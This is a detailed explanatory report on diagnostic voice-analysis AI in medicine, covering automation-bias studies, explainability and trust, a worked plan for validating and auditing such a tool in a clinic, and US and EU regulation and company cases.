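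The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune to bad advice. It can't show how much of the gap between the groups was automation bias in the strict sense, because no group worked without AI. The control group received correct advice on the cases where the other group received wrong advice, so the gap may partly reflect the benefit of good advice as well as the harm of bad advice. The trial also doesn't show that training is useless, since untrained doctors might have done worse.

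The same researchers then tested a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard benchmark and a red, amber or green accuracy rating for each recommendation, averaged from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw this warning scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

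This is one of the more promising results. For each case, the warning gave physicians a separate estimate of whether ChatGPT's answer was right, which the clinicians in Beijing did not have. It did not explain how ChatGPT had reached the answer.

But inserted errors may be unusually easy for other models to catch. Three competent models are likely to disagree with a recommendation that a researcher has changed from right to wrong. If a case is so misleading that ChatGPT gets it wrong on its own, the other models may well make the same mistake and show a green light.

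A voice clinic using this approach would need a second tool that makes mistakes on different patients than the first. If both models learned from the same recordings, both might respond to the same microphone or background noise, and a doctor would have no good reason to be reassured when they agreed. Two tools from different hospitals, with different training data, would make a better check. Both would still analyze the same recording of the patient, so a cough in the middle of a vowel could mislead both.

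### Letting clinicians look for themselves

A study at St. Olavs Hospital in Norway suggests that clinicians may want something other than an explanation. For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) spent 18 months following the developers of software that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video of the infant's movements. They also observed three clinicians as they assessed nine infants. The clinicians saw the software's prediction only after they had decided on the child's care.

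The developers had expected to need technical explanations of how the model worked. The clinicians couldn't say what they wanted when the developers asked them. Then the software gave the second infant a risk of 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried. One of them, a specialist called Hanne in the study, asked whether she could see what the model had detected in the video.

The developers responded with a graph of the predicted risk for each five-second stretch. The third infant's overall risk was low, at 8%, but the graph rose near the end. Hanne and a colleague replayed the last 30 seconds and saw a clenched fist. A clenched fist can be a sign of cerebral palsy, but without other signs it is usually a coincidence, and they could judge that for themselves.

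The software and the clinicians seriously disagreed only about the eighth infant. The software estimated a 76% risk of cerebral palsy, while the clinicians thought the risk was low. Hanne first wondered what she had missed. She watched the video again and assessed the infant's movements more formally, and the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to watch the child more closely.

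The study by Sporsem and colleagues included only nine infants and didn't measure whether the software was right. Specialists can usually make a confident diagnosis only when a child is one to two years old. The results show that the graph led clinicians to look again and that they valued this, but not that it improved their decisions. One of the researchers may also benefit financially if the software reaches the market.

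Sporsem and colleagues warn that their own solution could create an illusion of understanding. When the graph shows high risk as an infant clenches a fist, a clinician may conclude that the model reasons as she does. But the graph shows only when the risk was high, not whether the fist was the reason. This illusion could lead her to give the prediction too much weight. Hanne's reaction to the eighth infant shows how readily even an expert starts by doubting herself.

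For sound, the closest equivalent is a timeline of risk with a replay button. Feng's depression interface had a version of this, which plotted each utterance as a point and played that part of the interview when the point was clicked. This would be useful for a 45-minute interview, which a clinician can't listen to again in full. It would also suit signs she can hear for herself, such as a stutter, a slurred word or a long pause.

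A timeline is less useful for a sustained vowel like the teacher's "ah", which lasts a few seconds and sounds much the same throughout. The Beijing software could still show which recordings produced which votes. Suppose both votes for a precancerous or malignant lesion came from readings that included the "ee". The doctor could replay the "ee" and listen for strain. If she heard a chair scraping instead, she would know to record the vowel again.

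The method stops working when the cue is inaudible, because replaying the flagged seconds then gives the clinician nothing to judge.

Sporsem and colleagues connect their findings to a proposal by the computer scientist Tim Miller, who thinks decision tools should set out the evidence for and against several possibilities and let the expert choose, instead of recommending one answer and defending it. In the teacher's case, the card would list reasons for a benign lesion and reasons for a malignant one. This would improve on the present card, which gives reasons only for the winning category, but two unfaithful rationales might help the doctor no more than one. Weighing both would also take her longer, so Miller's approach suits decisions for which she has the time.

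### What should trust rest on?

These experiments are relevant to an older argument about whether a clinician should trust a model she can't understand. Some researchers think she shouldn't, and others think a good enough track record justifies trust.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can follow from the start, not opaque models with explanations added afterwards. One of her reasons is that an added explanation can't match the model completely, because an explanation that did would be the model itself. Chanda and colleagues illustrate another of her reasons with skin lesions. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature in the highlighted part of a mole will assume that the model used it, but the model may have used a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark in the same area.

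Interpretable models need training examples labelled with features that people understand, and Chanda and colleagues say that these models often perform less well. Rudin disputes that they are usually less accurate, particularly when the data already consist of meaningful measurements. A table of blood results fits that description better than a raw recording. Still, the evidence that embeddings outperform readable measures of the voice is limited, so a clinic shouldn't assume that it has to give up accuracy to get a model it can understand.

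Rudin's position still allows some cues that a doctor can't hear. Nobody can hear the difference between 1.6% and 1.9% jitter, but anyone with the recording and the right program can calculate it, and a simple model can show exactly how much that number counted. Her position does rule out, at least for serious decisions, a model that relies on an embedding whose numbers have no meaning for anyone. If such a model detected something real that no existing measure captures, patients wouldn't benefit until someone found a way to name and measure it.

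The philosopher Alex John London thinks that requiring doctors to understand how a tool works is a stricter standard than medicine usually applies. Doctors have prescribed effective drugs for decades without knowing how they worked, and have also given treatments with a convincing rationale that turned out to be useless or harmful. He argues that if an opaque tool is demonstrably more accurate than one doctors can understand, insisting on the understandable one could harm patients.

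The comparison with drugs has limits. A voice tool's accuracy can change with the microphone, the language and the noise of the ventilation, whereas a tablet is the same everywhere, although patients may respond to it differently. Drugs also usually reach patients after trials that measure outcomes in people who took them, while few voice tools have even been tested on a new group of patients recruited for the purpose. Under London's argument, the case for using a tool depends entirely on evidence of its accuracy, so a tool that relies on cues that clinicians can't hear and has no external validation fails his standard as well as Rudin's.

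Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that a doctor can be justified in believing an opaque system's result without following the calculation, if the result comes from a process that reliably gives right answers. Evidence of reliability includes tests against known results, checks that small irrelevant changes don't alter the output, expert judgement about the method, and a history of successes and failures. They add that a good reason to believe a result isn't enough to decide what to do for the patient, because that also depends on values and possible harms.

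It is hard for the clinician to know which accuracy record applies to her patient. The Beijing model was right for about two-thirds of the people tested at one voice clinic. That figure may not apply to the teacher, who is a man, a heavy voice user and perhaps a smoker, because the model may be more or less accurate in each of those groups. More validation reduces this uncertainty but can't eliminate it for an individual patient. Biopsies and blood tests have the same limitation, and doctors still use them.

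Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues also emphasise validation but are more sceptical about explanations. They doubt that current methods can justify an individual decision to a doctor or patient, and they recommend thorough testing both inside and outside the hospital where a model was developed. Chanda and colleagues agree that validation matters, but reply that doctors also need explanations that show both which parts of the input a model used and why, so that they can develop justified trust and diagnose better.

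The experiments so far support Ghassemi and colleagues' view of heat maps. In the X-ray study, most of the harm remained even though the explanations showed the fault. The melanoma results are somewhat more favourable to explanations in clinical terms, but the gain was small and may have other causes. Explanations can also help people other than the treating doctor. For example, researchers learned of a possible fault in the whole dysarthria model from the near-silent recordings behind it.

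Joshua Hatherley argues that people can rely on software, as they rely on a thermometer, but can't properly trust it. In his view, a patient who trusts a doctor counts on someone who has obligations and can be blamed for ignoring them, while software has no obligations and can't be blamed. He worries that if doctors increasingly defer to such software, patients will lose something that high accuracy doesn't replace.

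"Trust in a tool" usually means believing that its advice is sound, and the people behind the software, including its developers and the hospital that bought it, can deserve trust or lose it. Hatherley's distinction still matters in practice, especially when the cues are inaudible. If the doctor tells the teacher that his voice suggests a harmless lesion, he will assume that she heard something. If she heard nothing of the kind and is repeating what the card showed, he ought to know that, because he is then relying on the tool's record rather than her own assessment of his voice.

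## How to introduce, supervise and document a voice tool in a clinic

A voice tool's published results come from other clinics' patients, so a department that wants to rely on the tool has to find out whether those results hold for its own patients. A hypothetical voice clinic sees 400 hoarse patients a year, 20 of whom turn out to have a precancerous or malignant lesion. The clinic is considering a tool with the error rates of the Beijing malignancy alert.

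### Decide what the tool may change

The clinic first writes down which decision the tool may influence. For hoarse patients, a workable rule is that clinicians may bring a laryngoscopy forward because of an alert, but may not delay or cancel one because of anything the software shows. Under this rule, a false alarm leads to an earlier appointment, and a patient whose lesion the software misses keeps the original date.

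Once the clinic has written down the rule, it can estimate how much work the alerts will create. At the error rates from the held-out test, the alert would go off for about 17 of the 20 patients with a dangerous lesion and 78 of the other 380, or about 95 times a year. That is nearly two alerts a week, so the clinic should check whether it can offer two early appointments a week before it signs a contract.

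A rule this narrow won't save money on laryngoscopies. But the alert misses about one dangerous lesion in seven, so using it to skip examinations would mean that some patients who need one don't get it.

Home monitoring needs a more detailed rule because no examination is already scheduled. Cordio HearO is a phone app that compares heart failure patients' daily recordings with their earlier ones and notifies the clinic of changes that suggest fluid retention. *Cordio HearO Voice Monitoring System Highly Sensitive, Predicts HF Events Days Early* (Abraham, 2026) reports 2.65 unexplained notifications per patient per year. A clinic with 100 patients using the app would get about five of these a week. Someone has to phone the patient each time, and the clinic should decide in advance whether the caller may change a diuretic dose or only arrange a blood test.

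### What the supplier must disclose

The clinic needs six things from the supplier before it records anyone.

| Ask for | Why the clinic needs it |
|---|---|
| Training population: ages, sexes, diagnoses, and whom the developers left out | The Beijing developers excluded people with two voice disorders, and the clinic will see some |
| Languages and accents, with the number of speakers and of confirmed cases in each | A large total can hide a very small group |
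| Recording conditions: microphone, distance, room, speaking task | A different microphone may change the results |
| Subgroup results, with counts | The depression tool's overall sensitivity hid a much lower figure for men |
| Failure cases: typical misses and false alarms, and how often the tool returns no result | Staff can learn from them |
| Software version: which one produced the published figures, and how much notice the clinic gets of a change | An update can alter the error rates |

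The trial of HearO, called DETECT-HF, shows why the number of patients who speak each language matters. It included speakers of five languages, but 59.1% of its 563 patients spoke English and 1.4% spoke Arabic. That 1.4% is about eight people, too few to show whether the app works in Arabic.

Suppliers may resist giving this information, particularly about failure cases. They can reasonably withhold the recordings, which belong to other patients, and a written description with numbers is usually enough. A refusal to give subgroup counts or the version number is a good reason not to buy. The clinic sees 20 dangerous lesions a year, which is too few for it to produce reliable subgroup figures itself.

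### Run it silently on local patients

In a silent run, the software analyses the voices of the clinic's own patients, but nobody treating them sees the results. The clinic later compares the results with the laryngoscopy findings. DETECT-HF used this design at 46 sites in the United States, Israel and Spain. A trial registry entry on Syfrah describes a smaller study, in which people with implanted pressure sensors record their voices for 12 weeks and no clinical decision depends on the voice analysis.

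A silent run can't mislead a doctor, and it can expose faults that no published study would reveal. The Beijing model was somewhat less accurate on later patients even at the same clinic, and another clinic will have a different microphone, ventilation noise and accents. A silent run can also expose mundane problems, such as the undersized server in Copenhagen.

A silent run takes staff time without benefiting patients. If the recordings take five minutes per patient, staff will spend about 33 hours a year on them. If the tool is good, some patients with cancer will also wait longer than necessary. A silent run also can't show how clinicians will react to the output.

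Eight months would be a reasonable length for this clinic. By then it would have recorded about 250 patients without a dangerous lesion, enough to estimate the specificity to within 5 percentage points, but only about 13 with one, far too few to estimate the sensitivity. Every patient there has a laryngoscopy anyway, so the clinic can start using the alert while it keeps counting cases. A general practice where a reassuring result might delay a referral lacks that safeguard and should wait for better evidence.

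### Fix the threshold before anyone acts on an alert

The clinic should put the alert threshold in writing before turning on the alerts. Otherwise someone may raise the threshold during a busy month, and the clinic will miss more lesions without having decided to accept that.

Thirteen lesions are also too few to choose a new threshold reliably. Each one changes the measured sensitivity by almost 8 percentage points, and a setting that caught all 13 would probably do worse on the next 13. The Beijing votes come in sevenths, so there are few settings to choose from, and the supplier's authorisation may cover only one. The clinic would be safest keeping the supplier's threshold unless it produces more alerts than staff can handle, and testing any new setting silently on later patients.

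A fixed threshold can become unsuitable as the patients change. A yearly review deals with that better than adjustments along the way.

### Train staff on the tool's own mistakes

Staff should hear the local recordings that the tool got wrong. They should also know which diagnoses it can't give and which it often misses, such as sulcus vocalis in the case of the Beijing model. The Copenhagen researchers wished they had trained their dispatchers more, but the doctors in Pakistan were still swayed by some bad advice after a general course on AI. An hour on local mistakes may be more useful than such a course, although no trial has compared the two.

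Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), distinguishes two ways of relying too much on software: following wrong advice, and failing to act because nothing prompted the clinician to. The second would occur in this clinic if a doctor heard a harsh, strained voice but kept the original appointment date because the tool gave no alert. Recordings from cases of missed cancer are the best material for teaching clinicians to avoid this error.

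### Record the clinician's judgement first

In live use, before the software shows her anything, the doctor enters her suspected diagnosis and how soon she would examine the patient. This protects her first impression and gives the clinic a record to compare with her final decision. At 20 seconds per patient, these entries take little more than two hours a year.

Some doctors will click the first option to get past the screen. The clinic can spot this if one doctor's answers are nearly always the same. Answering first may also make a doctor more reluctant to accept good advice, as it may have done in Beijing.

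Dispatchers can't stop during an emergency call to fill in a form, so the software can log what they had already done when the alert appeared.

### Send disagreements to a reference test

When the doctor and the tool disagree, a reference test should decide. But the clinic has to define disagreement narrowly, because in Beijing clinicians and the model chose different categories in more than half of the assessments, far too many to justify an urgent laryngoscopy each time.

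If the doctor suspects a precancerous or malignant lesion or the alert flags one, the clinic brings the examination forward, even if the two disagree. This finds at least as many lesions early as relying on the doctor or the alert alone, but it also produces more false alarms.

When the Beijing clinicians and the model chose the same category, they were wrong about one time in five. The voice clinic examines patients even when the clinician and the model agree. A service that doesn't should also send a random sample of these patients for the reference test.

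For depression, the reference test is a clinical interview, which takes far longer than the voice recording. A practice should use a voice tool to flag patients only if it can offer them interviews.

### Audit the decisions that changed

Every few months, someone compares the doctor's first judgement, the tool's output, the doctor's final decision and the examination result. If this clinic's doctors reacted to the card as those in Beijing did, they would change about 50 wrong answers to right ones each year and about 21 right answers to wrong ones, which is few enough to review individually. The audit should also count the times a doctor rejected correct advice, which was the more common problem in Beijing.

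The number of days to laryngoscopy, for patients with and without an alert, matters more than the category because the clinic allowed the tool to change this timing.

Without a comparison group, an audit can't show that the tool caused an improvement. The clinic could withhold the card for a random fifth of its patients and compare the two groups, though those patients would miss any benefit from it. An audit without this comparison can still show that something has gone wrong.

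All of this depends on what the clinic writes down at the time. The teacher's record might look like this:

| Entry | What the clinic records |
|---|---|
| Recording | Date, room, microphone; two vowels and a sentence; no fault heard |
| Software | Version number; threshold of two votes in seven |
| Missing patient information | None |
| Doctor's judgement before the output | Benign lesion; laryngoscopy within three weeks |
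| Output | Benign lesion, four votes in seven; malignancy alert on |
| Decision after the output | Benign lesion; laryngoscopy within one week |
| Examination | Smooth polyp, no tissue taken; look again after voice therapy |

The last entry should stay open, because a later biopsy may find cancer in a polyp that doesn't shrink. The alert would then have been right, but a clinic that closed the record after the first examination would have counted it as a false alarm.

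### How long it takes to measure sensitivity

Only patients who have the disease contribute to an estimate of sensitivity. The number the clinic needs is roughly:

cases = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

p is the sensitivity the clinic expects, d is the margin of error it will accept, and 1.96 is the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval. For a sensitivity of 86% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.86 × 0.14 / 0.01 = 46.2, so the clinic needs 47 confirmed cases.

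| Margin of error | Confirmed cases needed | Time at 20 cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 21 | about 1 year |
| 10 points | 47 | 2 years and 4 months |
| 5 points | about 185 | more than 9 years |

Even 47 cases give only a rough estimate of the share of cases the alert catches. If it caught 40 of them, a more exact calculation gives an interval from about 72% to 93%.

DETECT-HF had the same difficulty despite far greater resources. The researchers followed patients until 76 of them had a first episode of worsening heart failure. The app had predicted 52 of these episodes, a sensitivity of 68.4%, with a confidence interval from 58% to 78.9%. The lower end of that interval fell just short of the 60% target the researchers had set in advance, yet the headline of Abraham's article calls the system highly sensitive.

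A tool's measured performance also depends on how a correct alert is defined. DETECT-HF counted an alert as correct if an episode followed within 31 days. Under this rule, 2.65 alerts a year at random times would "predict" about one episode in five. The app did much better than that, but a clinic that allowed 60 days would count more episodes as predicted by the same software.

A clinic can notice a bad failure in less than two years. If the sensitivity really is 86%, the chance that the alert misses four or more of the first ten dangerous lesions is only about 4%. The clinic could decide in advance to suspend the tool if that happens, and it would see ten patients with dangerous lesions in six months. Smaller declines would take longer to notice.

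Five clinics of this size could collect 47 cases in under six months by pooling their results, provided that they used the same model version, threshold and type of microphone. If the supplier changes the model every year, a single clinic will never reach 47 cases with any one version unless it keeps its old recordings and runs each new version on them.

### Follow up the patients the tool called negative

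Any cancer the alert misses is in a patient it did not flag. If the clinic examined only flagged patients, it would find 40 of its 47 patients with a dangerous lesion and never learn about the other seven. Its records would show a sensitivity of 100%, because every lesion it found would be in a flagged patient.

The voice clinic avoids this because every patient there has a laryngoscopy. A general practice can't examine everyone, and checking a random sample of unflagged patients works badly where the disease is rare. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 2% have a lesion. The alert leaves 781 people unflagged, three of whom have a lesion. If the practice sends 100 of the 781 for laryngoscopy, it will miss all three lesions about two-thirds of the time.

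The practice would do better to check the records of all 781 patients after about a year for referrals, biopsies and cancer diagnoses. This is slower and misses people who move away, but it costs much less than hundreds of examinations. Patients who come back still hoarse should have a laryngoscopy whatever the software showed.

### Consent and keeping the recordings

Patients should know about a silent run, even though its results don't affect their care. Chang, the founder of the company behind the depression tool Kintsugi Voice, described a different approach in slides for FDA titled *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*. The software ran in the background of a call and was "invisible to the patient". Consent aside, patients who don't know they are being recorded won't know to turn off the television or mention that they have a cold.

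The audit also needs the original recordings. If the supplier deletes them after analysis, nobody can listen again to a missed case or test a new version of the tool on past patients' recordings. But a voice can identify a patient even without a name attached. The clinic should therefore control the recordings itself, limit who can hear them, and set a deletion date after the audit ends, which for this clinic means keeping them for more than two years.

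The clinic should ask patients separately for permission to use a recording in their care, in the audit, and in training the supplier's next model. A patient who objects only to training can then stay in the audit. The clinic should also count refusals. If people with very poor voices refuse more often, its estimate of sensitivity may not apply to them.

### The rules in the United States

In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's current interpretation is a final guidance document from January 2026, listed on FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It replaced the 2022 version, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. Software is exempt only if it meets all four conditions:

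1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or offers recommendations, without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It lets her independently review the basis of the recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

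A tool that diagnoses from sound fails the first condition because it analyses a signal. For example, FDA treats software that diagnoses bronchitis or a sinus infection from coughs or recited sentences as a device. Software that predicts heart failure admissions from daily measurements is also a device. The Beijing tool would almost certainly count as one if someone sold it in the United States. A better written rationale wouldn't change that, because a tool has to meet every condition.

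FDA's idea of independent review is still useful to a clinic. The agency recommends that the supplier state the intended users and patients, the required inputs and their quality, how the developers built and tested the algorithm, and how it performed in different groups. The output should flag missing or corrupted data. FDA also expects the recommendation to rest on information the user can understand. A laryngologist could therefore review a recommendation based on jitter, but not one based on an embedding of 1,024 numbers, which nobody could interpret.

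The FDA does not accept that a professional can independently review advice for an urgent decision, because she is unlikely to have time. That would apply to an alert during an emergency call. The guidance contains no test for whether a displayed reason reflects how the tool reached its recommendation, so a clinic still has to ask the developer for such a test.

The FDA guidance is not legally binding, but it shows suppliers how the agency intends to apply the law. A US department should ask for the tool's FDA authorisation and check that the intended use covers the department's patients and the decision the tool will support.

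### The rules in the European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software intended for diagnosis is a medical device, and its manufacturer needs a CE mark to sell it. For most diagnostic software this requires a certificate from an independent assessor, called a notified body. The manufacturer must also keep collecting evidence after the sale and report serious incidents.

The AI Act classes AI in devices that need such a certificate as high-risk and places extra duties on suppliers and clinics. The supplier must provide instructions that cover the tool's accuracy, its known limits and, where appropriate, its performance in particular groups. It must also design the tool so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. The clinic must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

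These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the new start date for AI in medical devices. The earlier date was 2 August 2027, according to the business federation FEDIL. A tool already on the market by the new date may be exempt until its design changes significantly. A clinic buying a tool in December 2026 should therefore write the disclosures it needs into the contract.

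The law firm Steptoe notes that the Act's transparency obligations have generally applied since 2 August 2026. These are separate duties to inform people about certain kinds of AI, for example by telling them they are talking to a chatbot. They don't require the supplier of a laryngeal tool to give a clinic the tool's subgroup results.

When the high-risk duties apply, clinics will have to keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months. The invented clinic would see only about ten dangerous lesions in that time, so its audit would need logs from a much longer period.

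### Who answers for a wrong decision

Who must compensate a patient depends mainly on negligence and product liability law, which differs between countries and between US states. The rules above do not settle it, because FDA's guidance determines which software the agency regulates as a device and the AI Act divides duties between suppliers and clinics. EU members have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that explicitly cover software, so a patient there may have a claim against the manufacturer of a defective tool.

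A doctor should still expect to justify her decision. If she delayed a laryngoscopy because there was no alert, and the clinic's written rule forbids that, the missing alert will probably be a poor defence. If the supplier concealed a known weakness in the version she used, the supplier's share of the blame may be larger. In either case, the record of what she thought, what the screen showed and which version was running will be important evidence.

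### Kintsugi closes without clearance

Kintsugi, the California company behind the depression tool, announced on 11 February 2026 that it was closing its commercial business, according to AI Directory. It had not obtained FDA clearance. Hart (2026) reports in The Verge article *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* that the company was seeking authorisation through the De Novo pathway, for new kinds of lower-risk device with no existing equivalent. Kintsugi ran out of money while waiting to make its final submission.

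Innolitics' *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026) reports that Kintsugi spent $16 million on regulatory work over four years but never got to file its De Novo request. FDA therefore never ruled on the complete evidence. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells regulatory advice, blames the cost of gathering evidence before a product can earn anything. Kintsugi's founder, Grace Chang, told The Verge that the company had spent a lot of time teaching the regulator about AI. Government shutdowns slowed the process further.

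Chang's slides for the FDA list four one-hour meetings between 2022 and 2025, which supports the complaint about slowness. But the topics were reasonable, including the reference standard, the design of the main trial and whether the tool was useful in practice. The company compared the tool with a structured clinical interview, a better standard than the questionnaire in its published study. Chang also argues in the slides that a clear result for 65% of patients would be a huge improvement, because fewer than 4% of primary care visits include screening. But this compares how many people get a result, whether or not the result is right.

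Chang said in her closing statement, *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, that the company would release its core work publicly. A clinic may now be able to run the software without a supplier, but then nobody is obliged to correct faults, report incidents or explain a new version. Hart reports that Nicholas Cummins, a speech analysis researcher at King's College London, warned that software released this way often lacks the records of training and testing that a regulator would want to see. Hart also says that employers or insurers could use such software on people's voices without medical safeguards. A department buying any voice tool should ask what happens to its recordings and its audit if the supplier closes.

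### Noah Labs Vox has a designation, not clearance

Noah Labs Vox analyses a five-second daily recording for signs of worsening heart failure. On 25 March 2026, Noah Labs (2026) announced that the FDA had granted the tool a Breakthrough Device Designation. The company claimed "exceptional sensitivity" for the tool but gave no figure, and said its FDA trial was still to come.

A Breakthrough designation gets a company more contact with FDA staff and a faster review, but it does not allow the company to sell the device. FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program* explains that a company can request a designation at any time before its marketing application, and that the device must still meet the usual standards for safety and effectiveness. By 30 June 2026 FDA had granted 1,320 designations and authorised 210 of the devices. These figures don't give a success rate, because many of the other designations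 are recent, but they show that most designated devices had not been authorised.

Authorisation may rest on less evidence than a clinic would assume. Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026) notes that a notable number of breakthrough devices came through the 510(k) pathway, which typically requires no clinical trial of safety and effectiveness. Recalls have affected about one in ten of the authorised devices.

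Vox is not among the 210. Medical Device Network reported in spring 2026 that the company expected European approval by the middle of the year, based partly on a study called PRE-DETECT-HF. As of early December, Vox appears to have neither US clearance nor a CE mark.

Tundra Space's *Pre-Symptomatic Detection of Impending Decompensation in Heart Failure Through Voice Data* lists 123 patients in that study, at three sites in the Netherlands and Spain, each followed for six months after a hospital stay. If 30 of them got worse and Vox predicted 24 of those episodes, its sensitivity would be 80%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points.
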